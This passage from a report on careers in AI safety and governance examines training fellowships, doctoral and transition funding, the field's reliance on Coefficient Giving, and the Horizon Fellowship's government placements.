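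Clay had asked readers to imagine two applicants for a senior management job, one who had moved up from research and one with an MBA and long experience of managing people in a technology company. The same critic would choose the researcher, having managed to teach researchers to manage but not to teach managers enough about the technical work to set priorities. A former civil servant in the discussion agreed, and recalled that when they taught mathematics to non-technical staff at one organisation, everyone dropped out.

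The objection is strongest for people who direct technical research. Someone who organises a fellowship or manages relations with legislators needs to understand the subject, but can probably do the job without advanced mathematics. The work of a governance institute is also more familiar to experienced lawyers and officials than the work of a technical laboratory is to a general manager.

Operations training may also be scarce because beginners can do more damage there than in research. A weak research project usually wastes some of a mentor's time, while a badly run payroll or conference can harm the whole organisation. Employers therefore hesitate to take inexperienced operations staff, who then have nowhere to gain experience. Funding more trainees wouldn't solve this unless someone also agreed to take responsibility for their mistakes.

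The supply has grown since Clay wrote. According to an estimate from spring 2026, about seven fellowships for non-researchers take around 300 participants a year. The same estimate puts the existing workforce at a few hundred non-researchers and a few thousand researchers. If that is roughly right, the field was training about as many people per existing job for non-research roles as for research, even though the research programmes were far larger.

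Some newer programmes let participants practise on real projects. The Generator Residency offered 15 to 30 places in summer 2026 for people who wanted to run events, recruit staff or start organisations. MATS added a track for founders and other generalists that autumn. The residency and the track are both too new to show whether employers will hire their graduates for the posts they find hardest to fill.

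### Hundreds of applicants for one post

Employers may also be turning away people who could do the job. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who head organisations or work on recruitment. One organisation received 670 applications for one special projects post. Reading them would take about 56 hours at five minutes each, or less than six hours at the 30 seconds per CV that one interviewee described, though a reader going that fast would miss a lot.

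Employers can receive many applications without finding a good candidate. Some complained about applications written with AI, and one recruiter spoke to people who couldn't discuss the experience on their own CVs. Another organisation found that candidates with impressive operational backgrounds did badly in work trials. Although one employer regularly saw at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance, some posts stayed empty for months.

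The way employers hire may be part of the explanation. One senior applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Several employers asked questions about values that were easier to answer for people who had attended the right events or knew the field's vocabulary. Some openly preferred leaving a post empty to hiring the wrong person. That can be sensible when a bad hire would take up a supervisor's time for a year, but an organisation that expects dangerous AI within a few years also loses a good deal by waiting eight months.

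These accounts come mainly from applicants who answered a call for interviews after an earlier article on the same problem. People who had found work quickly had less reason to reply, and unsuccessful applicants can't easily know whether an employer overlooked their skills or found someone better. The interviews make poor selection a plausible cause of the vacancies, but they don't show how many vacancies it explains.

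One public health specialist had more than 20 years' experience, much of it in American federal, state and local government. Several people in AI safety told her that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for the field. Yet Teichman's governance interviews had found that government experience was a central part of what candidates lacked.

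## University funding and the Future of Life Institute fellowships

The posts that employers find hardest to fill require people who can run a project without close supervision, and few people learn to do that in a twelve-week fellowship. A doctorate gives them four or five years to learn. Students take courses in research methods, work on one question for far longer than a think tank would allow, and defend the result before specialists. Those who become lecturers or professors can choose their own topics, publish without a client's approval and take on students. Universities can therefore train the supervisors that the short fellowships lack.

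University research is also slow. Khan reviewed the OpenAI proposal in sixteen days. A student who started a thesis on it in autumn 2027 would finish around 2032, and a journal might take another year to publish the main findings, by which time Congress would probably have turned to other issues.

### Five years of pay

Most doctoral students depend on funding from a department or research council, which often comes with teaching duties or a topic that suits the supervisor. In 2021, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, offered an alternative. The *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021), from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, gives the original terms as $40,000 a year for living expenses and $10,000 a year for research costs. The fellowships funded work on "AI existential safety", which means reducing the risk that AI permanently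 destroys humanity's prospects.

The governance fellowships came later, and the first item about them in the Future of Life Institute's *US-China AI Governance Fellows* archive dates from September 2024. They fund only research on reducing the risks of AI competition between the United States and China, so a project solely on European regulation or American liability law would not qualify. The institute's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships* suggests topics such as lessons from earlier cooperation on nuclear safety, and whether arms control can work when military AI looks just like civilian AI.

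The Future of Life Institute's other two strands are for technical research. Its *Technical PhD Fellowships* pay the same as the governance strand, and its *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* support people who have recently finished a doctorate. The institute's *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (2022) gives the length of the postdoctoral award.

| | Governance doctorate | Technical doctorate | Technical postdoctoral post |
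|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly stipend (US, UK, Canada) | $40,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Length | Five years, with possible extension | Five years, with possible extension | Three years, renewed annually |
| Tuition and fees | Paid | Paid | Not applicable |
| Research fund | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Fellows listed | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| Pledge about company jobs | None stated | Yes | Yes |

The stipend for one doctorate totals $200,000 over five years, before tuition, which would pay for about twelve of GovAI's London fellows. Per month, though, the doctoral student costs less, at about $3,300 compared with more than $5,000 for a GovAI fellow, and works twenty times as long. Tuition narrows the monthly difference, sometimes by a lot.

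Five people have won governance awards: Ruofei Wang (University of Southern Denmark), John Ferguson (Cambridge) and Kayla Blomquist (Oxford) in 2025, and Kristy Loke (King's College London) and Oskar Galeev (Johns Hopkins) in 2026. The Oxford Internet Institute's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowship* describes one award, which funds a dissertation comparing how the United States, China and other countries seek status through AI. The dissertation draws on international relations theory and sociology, and few employers outside a university would pay someone to spend years on it.

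None of the five governance fellows has had time to complete a five-year doctorate, so the governance strand has no career results yet. The Future of Life Institute writes that its fellows have joined "leading institutions", but it doesn't publish where they went. Its list of technical doctoral fellows mostly gives the university where each person held the award. It gives a job title only for Zhijing Jin, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto.

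The Future of Life Institute evidently worries about academics leaving for companies. Its technical fellows must agree to donate half of their gross pay, including stock options, to charity if they join a company such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI within two years of finishing the fellowship. The pledge may keep some fellows in universities or non-profits, or it may deter applicants who might later want to work at such a company.

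### The pause in 2026

The Future of Life Institute took no applications for any of the three fellowship strands in autumn 2026. Its *Fellowships* page says the institute wants to reassess the programme's direction, gives no timeline and advises prospective applicants to "plan accordingly". The notice announces no change to existing awards.

Planning a five-year degree around these fellowships is difficult. The last governance deadline was 21 November 2025, around when many universities take applications for the following autumn. Someone who hoped to start in 2027 must now find a department that will fund the topic, pay their own way or wait. If the institute reopened applications in autumn 2027, the money would probably go to students starting in 2028, and the new programme might not include governance. Short-listed applicants also no longer get refunds of application fees for up to five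 universities.

The governance strand accepted students who had already started a doctorate if they had no other funding for work on the United States and China. Without this strand, some may have to switch to a topic that their department will support, even if they stay at the university and finish on time.

The reassessment comes before the programme has had time to produce many results. Someone who began a five-year doctorate in 2022 will finish in 2027, and the first class of governance fellows will finish around 2030. The institute can already judge its fellows' papers, but it can't yet know how many of them will become professors, join companies or leave research.

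In a field of about 500 people, the pause directly removes only two or three governance places a year. It matters more because one of the obvious alternative funders, the Cooperative AI Foundation, has also cut back. The foundation supports research on how AI systems with different goals can cooperate. In its first round, for doctorates starting in 2024 or 2025, it offered up to $40,000 a year for living costs, plus tuition. For 2026, it limited living-cost support to a few "Scholars", who ranked in the top 1% of applicants and could receive up to $40,000 a year for three years, according to *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*.

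The next round of the Cooperative AI Foundation's fellowship, the *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, offers $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing and productivity. It does not cover tuition or living costs, so it suits students who already have an income. Applications are due by 20 December 2026. The foundation accepts governance topics, but it wants "AI for cooperation" rather than "cooperation for AI", so a thesis on how the United States and China might cooperate would probably not qualify.

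Public funders support some related work. UKRI's *International fellowships to explore AI's impact on science* lists 29 early-career researchers in Britain, the United States and Canada, each with up to £250,000 for up to two years. Their projects include one on how AI changes the evidence that policymakers use and another on copyright and privacy obstacles to AI-driven research. The programme explicitly does not cover AI ethics in general, so a governance researcher can apply only with a question about AI's effect on science. The philanthropy Schmidt Sciences has a broader programme, AI2050, which aims to make AI benefit society in the long term. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, reported that AI2050's 2026 cohort had 22 early-career and six senior fellows.

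### Research that needs a university

Some governance questions require asking or observing people, such as whether officials understand a safety report or whether a warning label changes what users do. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues examined why researchers in AI safety and ethics do so little of this work in *Studying People to Study AI* (August 2026). They surveyed 93 researchers, 25 of whom worked mainly on governance, and interviewed 17, including four in governance. They recruited participants mostly through a conference on safe and ethical AI.

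Respondents in every discipline valued interviews, surveys, experiments and fieldwork more than they practised them. Governance researchers used these methods less than colleagues who study AI's social effects. One governance interviewee said that the studies AI policy needs are "non-existent yet". Lack of time was the most serious obstacle overall, followed by lack of money. On a scale from 0 to 4, governance respondents rated lack of time at 3.1, compared with an average of 2.6. The differences between disciplines were small enough to be due to chance.

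Research costs also varied widely in the interviews. One researcher said a computational paper cost under $1,000. Another had planned a study of how people interact with AI, using neuroscience methods, at an estimated $300,000, but couldn't run it after losing a major grant. The Future of Life Institute's $10,000 research fund would pay for ten of the computational papers or one-thirtieth of the neuroscience study. Each figure comes from one person, however, and neuroscience is an expensive way to study people; interviewing thirty civil servants, for example, would cost far less.

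Universities have ethics committees, which many non-profits and companies lack. A policy manager at a European non-profit told Bo and colleagues that their organisation makes up for this lack by funding student fellowships at universities. But universities don't always encourage such work. One student's mentors opposed research with human subjects. Another student planned to "shoehorn in" the topics they cared about while making their thesis look like ordinary AI research. A student's academic freedom in the first few years depends heavily on their supervisor, and a student who brings their own stipend probably has more of it.

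Bo and colleagues also criticise non-profit and company fellowships for "methodological insularity", by which they mean a preference for technical and quantitative methods. They consider the fellowships an effective way to train junior researchers, but suggest adding tracks for research with people or funding parallel programmes in governance.

The criticism is plausible, but the study didn't examine what fellows work on. It infers a bias in fellowships from the views of researchers across the field. The paper acknowledges that people who volunteered for an interview were probably already sympathetic to research with human subjects, and all of its authors do such research. At GovAI, where research-track fellows choose their own topics, the ten-week limit may be a bigger obstacle than any preference for certain methods. That is very little time to get ethics approval, recruit participants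 and analyse the answers, and one interviewee had to recruit several times because scammers kept signing up.

### After the doctorate

New PhD graduates who want to stay at a university usually take one or more postdoctoral posts, which are short-term research jobs. The Future of Life Institute's postdoctoral fellowship gives researchers unusual independence because it funds their own projects. It still requires a mentor at the host university to promise support in writing, according to Harvard's *Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*. But the institute has never offered a postdoctoral fellowship in governance, so even before the pause its governance students would have needed other funding after graduating. One possibility is GovAI's year-long Research Scholar post, which pays more than the institute's $80,000 postdoctoral stipend.

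Nobody appears to have published a count of permanent university jobs in AI governance. The September 2025 headcount left out ordinary faculty. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, 71% of respondents worked in academia, but that category runs from students to professors, and recruiting at a research conference would inflate the share. At least one of the institute's fellows, Jin, went on to a faculty job at Toronto, on the technical side.

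Academics who work on AI governance are hard to count, partly because few universities have a department for the subject. A law school hires a specialist in administrative law and a politics department hires someone in international relations, and either may turn out to write about AI. Candidates therefore have to impress a committee from their own discipline, which will look for articles in its own journals and may give little credit for a report that Congress used. People who spend several years at a think tank can find it hard to return to a university, however good their work was.

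A hypothetical example with invented numbers illustrates how tight the academic job market could be. If the world had 60 permanent professors of AI governance and each stayed for 30 years, two posts would fall vacant each year. If each professor graduated one doctoral student every two years, 30 new PhDs would be looking for work annually, or fifteen for each vacancy. New posts would improve the odds, but they depend on universities rather than on whoever funds the students. Most of the graduates would have to work elsewhere, which may benefit think tanks and governments.

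Biomedicine has had this imbalance between trainee funding and permanent jobs for decades. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) compared American postdoctoral researchers before and after a 1997 decision to increase the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. After the increase, people stayed in postdoctoral posts longer, but on average they didn't publish significantly more. American citizens stayed longer but didn't publish more, while foreigners with permanent residence published more and didn't stay longer. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes in those years, but one would expect longer postdoctoral stays when money for trainees grows faster than the number of permanent jobs.

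*Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* reviews earlier research and reports that biomedical scientists who took a postdoctoral post had lower lifetime earnings than those who skipped it. The post helped people get a tenure-track job, which can become permanent, but the chance of getting one fell considerably over time.

### What early grants did in other sciences

No causal study exists for AI governance, but funders in other sciences have made thousands of comparable decisions. Many rank applicants by score and fund everyone above a line. Applicants just above and just below the line are nearly equal in merit, so any large difference in their later careers probably comes from the grant. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. It is stricter than comparing fellows with all finalists because it uses only the finalists who almost won.

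*The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) applied this method to both successful and unsuccessful NIH applications from 1980 to 2000. Winning a grant led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%, but unsuccessful applicants still published about five papers each.

In *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2018) followed the careers of 14,276 people who applied to the same programme between 1996 and 2008 (NBER, *Postdoctoral Fellowships and Career Choice in Science*, 2018). A fellowship raised the chance of later winning another NIH award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points. For the R01, the standard grant for running an independent project, the increase was 4.6 to 6.1 points.

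The most detailed results come from a Dutch national scheme that awards €250,000 to researchers who recently finished a doctorate. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked applicants who did not win.

| | Just missed | Just won |
|---|---|---|
| Later applied for the scheme's mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
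| Won that grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years after the competition | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in later grants than the near-misses, not counting the original €250,000. Applicants in neighbouring ranks elsewhere on the list showed no such gap, so the grant itself, rather than a hidden difference in ability, probably led to the extra funding. The winners did not measurably outperform the near-misses in publications or citations.

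Part of the reason is that near-misses were less likely than winners to enter the next competition, though they hadn't left academia or the country more often. Among those who applied for the mid-career grant, 25% of near-misses and 44% of earlier winners succeeded. Based on the table, winners' higher application rate accounts for roughly a third to a half of the gap, and their higher success rate accounts for the rest. The earlier award may have impressed reviewers, or the money may have given winners time to write better proposals.

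In a larger study, the decision to apply mattered even more. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science* describes an analysis of more than 100,000 applications to 14 programmes in four countries. Early winners did better everywhere, mostly because they applied more often rather than because reviewers favoured them. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a British study from 2026, also found that winners later raised more money, but found no overall difference in academic output, though women who won improved their citations more than women who didn't.

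The studies differ on whether a grant makes its recipient more productive. The American study found one extra paper over five years, while the Dutch and British studies found no overall gain. Their findings on careers are much more consistent and show that an early award makes later awards more likely.

### How far this applies to AI governance

All of these studies follow people who had a doctorate or were close to one, so they don't measure the effect of funding the doctorate itself. Dutch biologists who narrowly missed the grant usually stayed in academia, whereas someone who can't fund a doctorate in AI governance may never start one, and may go to a think tank, a ministry or a company instead. So the award could have a larger effect on who becomes an academic than the Dutch figures suggest, but a smaller one on who works in AI governance at all.

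Early success may also matter less in a field with few later grants to win. But if there are only a few funders and their staff know each other, one award could improve a researcher's chances with all of them. The Dutch result on professorships needs particularly careful interpretation, because if the number of professorships is fixed, raising one person's chance from 19% to 28% lowers someone else's. Similarly, a fellow hired for an institute's only vacancy displaces the runner-up.

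The Future of Life Institute has too few fellows to run a study like the Dutch one. Reliably detecting a gap of nine percentage points takes roughly 350 people on each side of the funding cutoff, and the institute lists 24 fellows across all three strands. Several funders could get closer to that sample size by pooling their records of winners and near-misses, as the six funders in the RoRI study did.

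Without waiting for more data, funders could tell unsuccessful applicants how close they came. Both Bol and colleagues and RoRI recommend this, since good researchers often take a narrow rejection as a judgment of their ability. Giving this feedback costs almost nothing, but it only works if applicants can enter another round. People who narrowly missed a governance award in the November 2025 competition had nothing to reapply for in 2026.

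## Coefficient Giving's grants and reliance on few funders

People who can't get a funded doctorate, or who left university long ago, can apply for a transition grant instead. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, runs one of the broadest schemes. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient also funds many of the fellowships that its grant recipients might apply for.

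### What a transition grant pays for

Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* is open to people at any career stage and in any country. It can pay for a degree, an unpaid internship, a professional certificate, or a few months of independent study and job hunting. Its examples of suitable applicants include a management consultant who wants three months to explore other careers and a professor who wants a year's sabbatical. Its two priorities are AI and biological risk.

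The application consists mainly of a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a half-page budget and a two-page CV. People can apply at any time, and Coefficient aims to decide within six weeks, sometimes after a short video interview. Reviewers accept that an applicant's plan may not work out, but they look for people who have thought hard about global catastrophic risks and can explain how the grant would lead to a career that reduces them.

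Coefficient also considers whether its money would make a difference. It may turn down a promising applicant who has equivalent funding elsewhere, but will consider a doctoral student whose existing funding comes with teaching duties or limits the choice of topic. GovAI and MATS, by comparison, have not measured how much difference their support makes, even afterwards. However, Coefficient's reviewers rely on applicants to describe their own alternatives, and applicants have an incentive to understate them.

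Coefficient doesn't publish a typical grant size. Open Philanthropy's *Support for career development and transitions* gives a total of $6,725,013 for 2022 to 2024, but not the number of recipients. BlueDot Impact is a training organisation that recently started making its own grants. Its *Career Transition Grants* lists 84 awards worth $5.3 million, ranging from $20,000 to $200,000 and averaging about $63,000. At that average, Coefficient's total would have supported about 107 people over three years, only some of whom would have gone into AI governance.

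The published results are four success stories, two of them about people who went into AI governance. Cecil Abungu, a constitutional lawyer, received a grant in early 2020 and spent a year with two research groups, one of which is now the Institute for Law and AI. A second grant supported his doctorate on law and AI at Cambridge. Robi Rahman, a former chemical engineer, used his grant for four months of part-time study and internships, and now works on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit.

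A third recipient, Bryce Cai, moved into testing AI models for biological risks and estimates that he would have done so several months later without the grant. Coefficient hasn't published how many recipients left the field or never entered it, or what happened to the applicants it narrowly rejected.

### Six months for a lawyer

In a hypothetical case, a lawyer in Washington who earns $180,000 a year wants to spend six months studying who should pay when an AI system causes harm. She budgets $33,000 for living costs, $4,800 for health insurance and $2,200 for travel and a course. She gets a grant for the full $40,000, which is less than half of what she earns in six months.

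The grant lets her resign without emptying her savings. She still gives up $90,000 in salary, so she is $50,000 worse off before tax, and her employer stops paying into her pension. She also has to handle the tax on the grant herself. BlueDot, for example, says that its grants create no employment relationship and that it can't give tax advice.

The lawyer also has no supervisor. BlueDot asks for weekly updates and holds regular check-ins, which should keep the project moving, but the person she talks to may know little about liability law. Abungu worked alongside research groups during his first grant. She could look for a similar group to host her before applying, since neither funder promises to find her one.

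No one promises a grant recipient a job when her funding ends. GovAI applicants wait about six months between the deadline and the start of the fellowship, so her money could run out just as the fellowship begins. If she finds a job after four months, BlueDot will want the remaining money back, and Coefficient may reduce a grant when the recipient has other income. These rules free money for other people, but they also stop her from keeping the last two months' funding as a reserve in case the new job goes badly.

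### Coaching as well as money

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places specialists in American government, offers grants and coaching through its Career Accelerator. *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* describes nine months of part-time, remote support, including a mentor with policy experience, optional training, help with applications and introductions to hiring managers. Participants can also request up to $100,000 to cover the costs of, for example, taking an unpaid policy job or moving to Washington. The limit in the first round was $50,000, according to *Horizon Career Accelerator 2025*.

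| | Coefficient Giving | BlueDot Impact | Horizon's Accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | No published range | $20,000–$200,000 | Up to $100,000, on request |
| Time required | Depends on the plan | Full-time | Up to 5 hours a week in training, then usually under 2 |
| Personal support | None listed | Check-ins, some introductions | Mentor, training, help with applications, introductions |
| Who can apply | People in any country | Excludes 23 countries and territories, including China and India | Mostly people with the right to work in the US |
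| Wait for a decision | About six weeks | About two weeks | Two to three months after the deadline |

Admission to the Accelerator does not guarantee a grant or a host organisation. Horizon mentions academics who want to "explore an affiliation" with a Washington organisation as possible participants, but they would still have to obtain one. The main advantage for the lawyer is that she could keep her job while finding out whether she likes policy work and whether anyone wants to hire her. She could then apply for funding if an offer required it. The Accelerator would be less useful if she wanted to write a long paper, because it trains people to get and do policy jobs.

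Horizon's early grants were well below the maximum. *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), a Horizon job advertisement, reports more than 60 participants in the first two cohorts and about $400,000 in grants. Another advertisement, *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*, reports 15 approved grants. If both describe the same grants, the average was about $27,000, roughly two-thirds of what the lawyer needs.

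Horizon plans to take 100 to 150 people a year into the Accelerator and give out at least $1 million. That minimum would average $7,000 to $10,000 per participant, so most would have to rely on the coaching. Horizon hasn't published a placement rate. Two unnamed participants credit the program with getting them into policy work, one within months rather than the years they had expected.

### One funder behind many programmes

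The lawyer could try a fellowship instead, but Coefficient probably funds that too. Horizon and MATS both started with grants from Open Philanthropy. Records of the grants are scattered. Open Philanthropy lists ten to GovAI, while Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)* covers research by a single MATS cohort. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, has copies of other records, for example in *ERA*.

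| Recipient | Sum | Purpose | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | $13.0 million | Mostly general support, 2020 to February 2025 | Open Philanthropy |
| BlueDot Impact | $2.5 million | General support for two years, awarded in 2024 | Longterm Wiki |
| ERA | $2.3 million | Two fellowship programmes and a conference, 2025 | Longterm Wiki |
| MATS | $2.3 million | Research by the winter 2024–25 cohort | Good Ventures |
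| Pivotal | $870,000 | Fellowship programmes | Open Philanthropy |
| Training for Good | $460,000 | Running costs and a fellowship in EU technology policy | Open Philanthropy |
| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | $350,000 | Summer research fellowship, 2025 | Good Ventures |

Coefficient Giving has supported four of the nine fellowships in Clay's alumni dataset: GovAI, MATS, ERA and Pivotal. These four account for 487 of the 665 entries, or nearly three-quarters. Some of their fellows attended before the grants listed here, and other donors paid part of the costs.

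Coefficient's share of those costs is harder to establish. Its two grants to GovAI in February 2025 total $3.4 million, equal to 29% of what GovAI spent that year. The true share could be higher if more grants followed, or lower if some of the money was for later years. The same calculation is not possible for the other programmes because they have not published their budgets.

AI safety as a whole also appears to depend heavily on Coefficient. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest based partly on guesses, estimates that Coefficient gave $400 million in 2025, followed by Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, with $60 million. Coefficient accounts for about 74% of the combined total for the six funders with clear, non-zero 2025 figures in the digest. These figures include technical research, which costs far more than training governance researchers, and count some money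 twice when one funder gives to another.

### The case against a dominant funder

Critics worry that a dominant funder narrows the questions that researchers ask. Coefficient is "particularly interested" in applicants who have thought deeply about catastrophic risks or the long-term future, and BlueDot requires a credible connection to reducing catastrophic risks. A labour lawyer who wants to study how employers monitor staff with AI would struggle to qualify for either grant, even with a good project. If fellowships with the same backing apply similar standards, their alumni will later supervise others with similar interests.

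The criteria show which applicants have an advantage, but not how much the research would differ with other funders. Coefficient Giving invites proposals for a range of AI governance work, including legal analysis, policy reports and traditional academic research, though it chooses the subject areas. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), chief executive Alexander Berger acknowledges the danger of treating grantees "almost like subcontractors" who carry out the funder's plan, and says he wants to avoid it.

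Dependence on one funder also means that one decision can threaten many jobs. Open Philanthropy gave FABRIC, which it supported from the same budget area as ERA and MATS, a $582,000 "exit grant" to cover about a year of operations. A year's notice is decent, but an organisation that can't replace the money in that time will have to cut staff. If Coefficient lost interest in training, several fellowships could face this at once, and their alumni would compete for jobs at institutes that had lost the same donor.

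Applying to several funders protects individuals only if the funders decide independently. In May 2026, Coefficient announced that it would evaluate career applications jointly with BlueDot for several weeks, though Coefficient would still make the final decisions. A candidate with a 30% chance at each of three funders would have about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of getting at least one grant if the funders judged independently, but only a 30% chance if all three followed the same reviewer's opinion. A joint review saves everyone time, but it moves a candidate closer to the 30% case.

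Other options for individuals have also become less certain. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, is closing. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, will accept individual applications but had only about $1 million to start with (*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*). The Future of Life Institute has paused its fellowships.

Coefficient's defenders can point out that hardly anyone else was willing to fund AI safety. When Coefficient began doing so in 2015, few philanthropists took the risks seriously, according to Berger. In 2019, it made a first grant of $250,000 to a student side project that later became MATS. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, whereas recent cohorts have had around 100 fellows. Berger is describing his own organisation's successes, but the large funding gap between Coefficient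 and the next-largest funder, even in 2025, supports his account.

Without Coefficient, the field would probably have had less research on catastrophic risks, rather than the same amount with more varied backers. That is a good reason for gratitude, but the programmes are still vulnerable and need additional donors. A large organisation can find them. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters of a technical safety institute, including Coefficient. An individual applicant, such as a lawyer who needs $40,000, can hardly find that many.

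### New money and its ties to AI companies

More donors are arriving. Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025. Donors other than Good Ventures provided more than $200 million of that, over twice as much as the year before. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecasts that in 2026 Longview will give $350 million to AI safety and the OpenAI Foundation will give $250 million. The foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to the field in 2025. BlueDot Impact has already passed the *Bulletin*'s forecast of $4 million. Its *Grants* lists awards of about $11.9 million across four schemes, including 1,359 small grants that average about $3,200.

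Coefficient's share should therefore fall, but how far depends on its own plans. The digest forecasts that Coefficient will give $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, or about 56% of the total forecast for the nine funders with clear figures. But Berger warned in March that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. If Coefficient's giving stayed at $400 million and the other forecasts were right, its share would be 34%. Little of the new money is specifically for governance careers, and the OpenAI Foundation's interests within AI safety include cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

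Some of these donors have a financial interest in the companies that governance researchers study. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, owns a stake in OpenAI. On 14 September 2026, Bass (2026) alleged that Good Ventures held Anthropic shares worth more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million in early 2025. Bass called for a congressional investigation and argued that organisations funded by Good Ventures can't afford to let Anthropic fail. Bass names METR, which evaluates AI models, and the Tarbell Center, the journalist training programme in Clay's dataset.

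Three days later, Crozier (2026) reported in the Washington Examiner that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI's possible harms (*Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*).

If Bass's figures are right, Good Ventures has a large conflict of interest, and its grantees should disclose it when they write about Anthropic. But Bass also describes METR as being on Anthropic's payroll, which doesn't follow from a donor owning shares, and gives no example of a grantee changing a conclusion to protect the share price. The theory would be hard to disprove, because a reassuring evaluation would help Anthropic's reputation, while an alarming one would support Bass's claim that fear of AI is good for business.

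In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, a response to the wider criticism, Johnston (2026) accepts that many groups warning about AI are well funded and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism, but argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the attacks because they want AI left unregulated. That may be true of some critics, but their motives don't affect whether a funder has a conflict of interest. A better test would compare what researchers with and without this funding conclude about the same company. An institute that replaces some of Coefficient's money with a grant from the OpenAI Foundation depends less on a single donor, but gains a financial tie to another company it may need to criticise.

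## The Horizon Fellowship and privately paid government staff

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, also paid for people to work inside the American government. In summer 2022, 15 specialists in AI and biosecurity began placements in Washington. In a placement, one organisation selects and often pays someone to work for another, such as a senator's office. Open Philanthropy supported ten at think tanks, three at federal agencies and two in Congress.

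The idea came from Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who helped launch CSET, a think tank known for its early work on export controls. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he describes recruiting staff for CSET in 2019. Many people knew the technology well but had never worked in policy, which made them risky to hire. It was often easier to hire someone from policy and teach them the basics of AI. Zwetsloot tried to advise the technical people, but there were few programmes he could send them to.

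Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, agreed to house a trial of the fellowship because Zwetsloot had never run a non-profit. It provided almost $3 million for the first class, or a little under $200,000 per fellow. The programme then moved to a new organisation, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022 with Zwetsloot as executive director.

### From application to first day

Applications for the 2027 fellowship closed on 30 August 2026. According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), Horizon selects fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, and planned to make most offers by the end of November. Candidates need to know their technology well, whether from a job, a degree, research or self-study, but they don't need policy experience. Each applies to one of three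 tracks: the executive branch, Congress or think tanks.

Training lasts about ten weeks, from January to March. It is part-time and remote, so fellows can keep their jobs. They learn how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. The course ends with a weekend in Washington, where they meet people who work on technology policy. The lessons cover much of what Teichman's governance employers found missing in technically strong candidates.

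Fellows look for a host in April and May. They decide which organisations to approach, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. Hosts can refuse a fellow, but most fellows get more than one offer.

Horizon starts paying fellows a salary when their placements begin, usually in the summer. The host assigns and supervises the fellow's work. A first term lasts twelve months, or six for junior fellows, and Horizon may renew it once. Fellows can change hosts between terms, for instance by spending a year at a think tank and then a year in Congress.

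### Pay and eligibility

For 2027, Horizon added a senior level for people who have already led teams or organisations. It expects hosts to give them more responsibility, such as running a line of work or advising senior officials. In summer 2026 it recruited for a separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which Ogar (2026) describes in detail in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*.

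| | Base salary | Typical experience | First term | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | $78,000 a year | Under 3 years, no PhD | 6 months | Think tanks |
| Fellow | $130,000 | 3 years or more, or a PhD | 12 months | Agencies, Congress, think tanks |
| Senior fellow | $190,000 or more | 12 years or more | 12 months | Agencies, Congress, think tanks |
| Rapid Response fellow | $170,000 to $200,000 or more | 2 to 6 years or more | 12 months | Executive branch |
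| Rapid Response senior fellow | $250,000 or more | 10 to 15 years or more | 12 months | Executive branch |

Fellows in the regular programme also receive $17,000 towards benefits such as health insurance, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. Each therefore costs Horizon at least $150,000 a year, not counting staff time. The same money would pay three-month stipends for seven GovAI fellows in Washington.

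The Washington lawyer who earns $180,000 would lose $50,000 in salary over a year as an ordinary Horizon fellow. She would lose about as much in six months on a transition grant. If a think tank took her, she might still get to write about AI liability, but in a senator's office she would work on whatever the senator needed.

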